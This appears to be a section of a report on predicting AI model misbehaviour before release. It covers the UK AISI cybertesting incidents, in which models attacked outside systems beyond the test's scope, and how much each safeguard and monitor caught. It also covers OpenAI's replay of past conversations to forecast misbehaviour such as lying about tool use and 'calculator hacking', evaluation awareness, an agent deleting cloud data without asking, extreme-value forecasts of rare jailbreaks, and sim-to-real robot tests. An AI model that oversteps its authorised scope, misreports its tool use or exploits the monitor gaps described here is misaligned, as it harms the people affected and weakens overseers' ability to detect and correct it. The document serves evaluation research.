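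This clearly resembles OpenAI's decision in 2025. Both companies had a weak warning about one version of a model and strong evidence that people liked using it. A small drop on a broad set of tests is easy to dismiss because it is often noise. But a serious fault may also lower the average only slightly if it appears under only a few conditions.

### Would the monitors have noticed?

Anthropic also ran its safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents, as *RealHarm* had done with chatbot failures. The filters that block hacking on its public models would have stopped all three. This is limited evidence, because the filters react to the instructions for the exercise before the model does anything, but they also flagged more than 40% of the models' later turns.

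A second safeguard checks each action a coding agent takes and can block it. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise.

A third monitor reads transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, it flagged about half. But the monitor caught the internal model's incident only because that model had written about the harm it had caused, so hiding the reasoning would have made the monitor miss it.

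Anthropic's newest monitors, which can halt a run, reliably catch all of this behaviour. But Anthropic built them in response to these incidents, so the result is only weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of intrusion.

### One behaviour, many rates

The AISI incident is one of the few with a published count of all the runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* gives the total as 10 of 122 runs, including some with an OpenAI model, and reports that AISI found no real-world harm. The two accounts evidently use different thresholds for harm. AISI was also unsure when the agent had understood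 that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

These counts give very different impressions of how common unauthorised actions are:

| Runs counted | With unauthorised actions | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| AISI's other tests | 1 | 79 | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's search in July | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
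| Anthropic's wider search by September | 7 | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The figures are all correct, but the rows define a failure slightly differently. The wider search included training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking, so in nearly all of its transcripts the model had no reason or no means to enter an outside system. The 21% is a rough estimate, because it comes from 43 runs and its 95% interval is about 11% to 35%.

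A customer wants to know how often the model would cause harm in ordinary work, which is the chance that such conditions arise multiplied by the chance of harm when they do. If one task in a million had them and the model then acted harmfully a third of the time, the rate would be one in three million tasks. The simulations give only a doubtful estimate of the chance of harm under these conditions, and they don't measure how often the conditions arise. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because nobody has told the model to attack anything and the usual filters are on. Both are good reasons, but the attempts to leave a sandbox during ordinary coding tasks suggest that the recklessness isn't limited to hacking.

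### METR's review

Anthropic's August risk report, published after the first disclosures, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The limitations it lists include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were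 not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is safe because it lacks an ability, its good behaviour in thousands of scenarios contributes little to the conclusion that it is safe. That conclusion would not extend to a more capable model, even if the new model passed the same scenarios.

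Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it made no redactions and the reviewers' conclusions did not change. METR's investigation of the four incidents is a separate project with much wider access. Under the agreement Anthropic announced in September, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The first term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. An outside investigator with this access could count how often models met similar conditions and behaved well, which would help supply the missing denominators.

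## Pre-release predictions checked against later behaviour

A developer that keeps records of ordinary use has the total reply counts needed to calculate how often a model misbehaves, which outsiders lack. It can predict a new model's rate of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, then release the model and measure the actual rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

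### Replaying old conversations

Their method works like this:

1. Choose messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grading model check each reply for every known kind. The share of bad replies is the prediction.
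5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

Users determine how conversations after release vary and how common each variation is, so nobody has to choose a perturbation family. Checking predictions against these conversations is therefore much closer to random sampling than testing a list of hand-picked changes.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

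The team fixed only the GPT-5.4 predictions before it knew the outcomes. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April set, so those predictions were blind but not strictly pre-release. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured its own method.

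### How close the predictions came

Across the series, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to the company's summary, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). These are some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
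| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21.

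Of the 20 predictions, 12 were too low and 7 too high. All five that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error when deciding whether to release a model. One fault in the replay might have caused several of these misses, so the pattern may not recur with other models.

Assuming that nothing will change and reusing the previous model's rates takes much less work. The replay came closer than this method in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the study's main hypothesis failed. Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the replay, because a prediction of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed, and nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be. Still, the replay gave OpenAI warning that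 lying about tools would triple, which assuming no change could not have done.

The study also compared the replay with tests from OpenAI's system cards, which reuse real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the older tests in 7. Three of the older tests' six misses were on extremism, where those tests recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't predict a change. Without those three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the older tests in 7.

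The replay predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates more accurately than the older tests in 6 of 9 categories. An average advantage that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time, but the team doesn't treat it as confirmation because of the late corrections. The predictions registered in March, before the release, did not clearly beat either alternative.

The study compares the replay with handcrafted tests only on evaluation awareness, so we can't tell from it how well a set of rewordings would have predicted the same failure rates.

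### Where the errors came from

A prediction can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the messages were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the replay.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. If the replay had been perfect, the worst GPT-5.4 prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the errors arose mainly because the replay generated replies with different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

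Changes in what people ask had a smaller but not negligible effect. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that weekly variation.

The method works to some extent even with old public data. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time. An outside auditor could learn something from this data, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing between two similar models.

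### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations look much more like real use than handcrafted tests do. GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own behaviour and judged whether each came from a test. It classified 5.4% of transcripts from real use and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with at least 98.9% in every group of traditional tests. The clue was often as simple as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored 62% to 76% of the time, compared with 0.12% in real use.

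These figures come from the easiest case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In practice, a new model has to continue conversations that another model began. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a replay, using coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, while the rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which several older models had produced. Astra may simply raise the possibility of being tested more often in any setting. Still, a developer can't assume that a replay that looked real to an old model will look real to a new one.

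### Agents that use tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent may run hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the commands. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real ending and a replayed one and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the replayed ending 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

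The original session helps least when the new model does something the old one never did. New kinds of failure are also most likely to appear then, so a good average realism score may hide poor realism in the runs that matter most.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 such tasks for Astra. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, but better behaviour may not explain all of it. The flags depend on reading the model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour.

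### What past conversations cannot contain

A replay covers only the situations in its sample. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The ChatGPT study left out business customers, developers who build on the models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It therefore would not have included the earlier example of an outside-family shift, a request for help with forgery inside an attached file.

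Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities and tools that the old model lacked, or what tricks they will invent to get around the new model's refusals. The replay stops after one reply, so it misses harm that builds up over a longer conversation, although early trials with several replies did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The choice of situation mattered a lot in tests of Astra. Astra never attacked the off-limits targets planted in OpenAI's own hacking exercise. The UK's AI Security Institute then simulated hard security exercises in which internet access appeared to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The institute doesn't yet know how far Astra's suspicion that the targets were fake explains these results. Ordinary office coding contains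 few such situations, so replaying more of it would hardly have helped predict the attacks.

The replay suits failures that appear under ordinary conditions after an update, because it puts the updated system back into those conditions. The hand-chosen tests missed two such failures, GPT-4o's flattery and Waymo's school-bus violations. When the team applied the replay retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, they found the hacking in their search for new misbehaviour.

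For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found no new kinds of misalignment. The team concludes from this that no new kind is more common than about one in 35,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies should contain about 20 examples, and would contain fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. But this reasoning depends on the search finding every behaviour with ten or more examples, and the only evidence that it does is that it found one fairly common behaviour.

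### Extrapolating to rare failures

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to it shows the bad behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, the probability is 0.001, and a tester who tried the request once would probably see a refusal.

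The largest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow with the size of the set. The method measures how fast it grows in a small set and extends the trend:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries that score above s) = a × s + b, where a is negative.
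4. Among n queries, the worst should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of all queries would exceed. Putting 1/n into the line gives s = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert back with p = exp(−exp(−s)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three distributions, whatever distribution the draws come from. The method assumes the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives this line.

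Suppose the worst query in 100 works one time in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 works one time in 1,000. Fitting the line through these two points gives a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. The forecast is then:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Weak queries can also add up. If each of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

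Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The method used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how bad the worst query would be among another 10,000 to 90,000. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

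Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, which is usually tiny. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that signalled the behaviour. The average forecasting error fell to a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude). The researchers also forecast whether the worst query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

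The method assumes that the later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that only their number grows. This held in the experiments because one model wrote both sets. The experiments did not involve a product release. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, as the programs that learned to beat KataGo did, and a line fitted to earlier attempts can't be used to predict the effect of a new approach. Jones and colleagues leave such changes to later work.

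### Simulated and real robots

For robots, the usual check is whether policies that do well in simulation also do well on real hardware. In *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of simulated rooms and objects and tested several policies there without extra training. They compared the results with real ones from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced benchmark that uses physical robot arms. For picking up objects, the correlation between simulated and real performance was 0.96. The real figures came from 752 trials and gave credit for partial success, but each point in the correlation is a policy, so there are far fewer than 752 points. The correlations for opening and closing drawers and doors were also positive, but they were based on fewer trials and were more uncertain.

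*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) ranked four policies by their performance on 120 simulated tasks, and the order matched that of their RoboArena ratings. A random ranking of four policies would match one time in 24. A stronger baseline than chance is to assume that newer models are better. Ranking the policies by when the papers on their underlying models were published gives the same order.

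Simulated tests can rank robots in the right order and still be far off on how often each one fails. Suppose three robots fail in 1%, 2% and 4% of simulated runs and in 10%, 20% and 40% of real ones. The rankings match and the correlation is exactly 1, but every simulated failure rate is a tenth of the real one. In *RoboLab*, the ratings are Elo scores, like those of chess players, rather than success rates, and their correlation with simulated success was only 0.68. For this reason, *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the gap in success rates separately from ranking errors, along with differences in how the robot moves.

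A ranking from ordinary conditions may also change under new ones, as it did in *LIBERO-MOR*.

*MolmoSpaces* and *RoboLab* also report perturbation tests in simulation, but not on real arms. In *MolmoSpaces*, covering the wrist camera cut π0.5's success rate to 2%, and covering the outside camera cut it to 20%. In *RoboLab*, the same model succeeded in 60% of runs with the wrist camera moved and 85% with the outside camera moved. In both, π0.5 depended more on its wrist camera. Yet in *LIBERO-RIG*, which used other tasks and differently trained models, moving the main camera generally did more harm. The high correlation on picking does not establish which result a real robot would reproduce.

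A stricter check would test whether particular failures in the simulator recur on the hardware. The humanoid study came close, since policies from one training method all failed on soft ground in simulation, and policies from the same method all fell on a real gym mat. Yang, Dagli and colleagues leave comparisons of single tasks and movements to future work.

### Which shifts these studies tested

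| Study | Source of the prediction | Checked against | Class of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Conversations with the previous model | Conversations with the new model, weeks or months later | In-range, with some drift in what people asked |
| Extreme-value forecasting | 100 to 1,000 queries | Up to 90,000 more from the same source | In-range |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Simulated picking, opening and closing | The same kinds of task on real arms | Partly outside-family, for average scores only |
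| *RoboLab* | 120 simulated tasks | Ratings from other tasks on real arms | Partly outside-family, for the ranking only |

The robot studies are hard to classify. Real objects slip and real cameras blur in ways that no simulator setting reproduces exactly, so moving from simulation to reality always includes some change outside the tested families. But the policies in *RoboLab*, and π0.5 and its relatives in *MolmoSpaces*, had trained on data from real arms, so the simulator was the new environment for them. Their success on real arms is therefore weak evidence about changes that neither the tests nor the training data covered.
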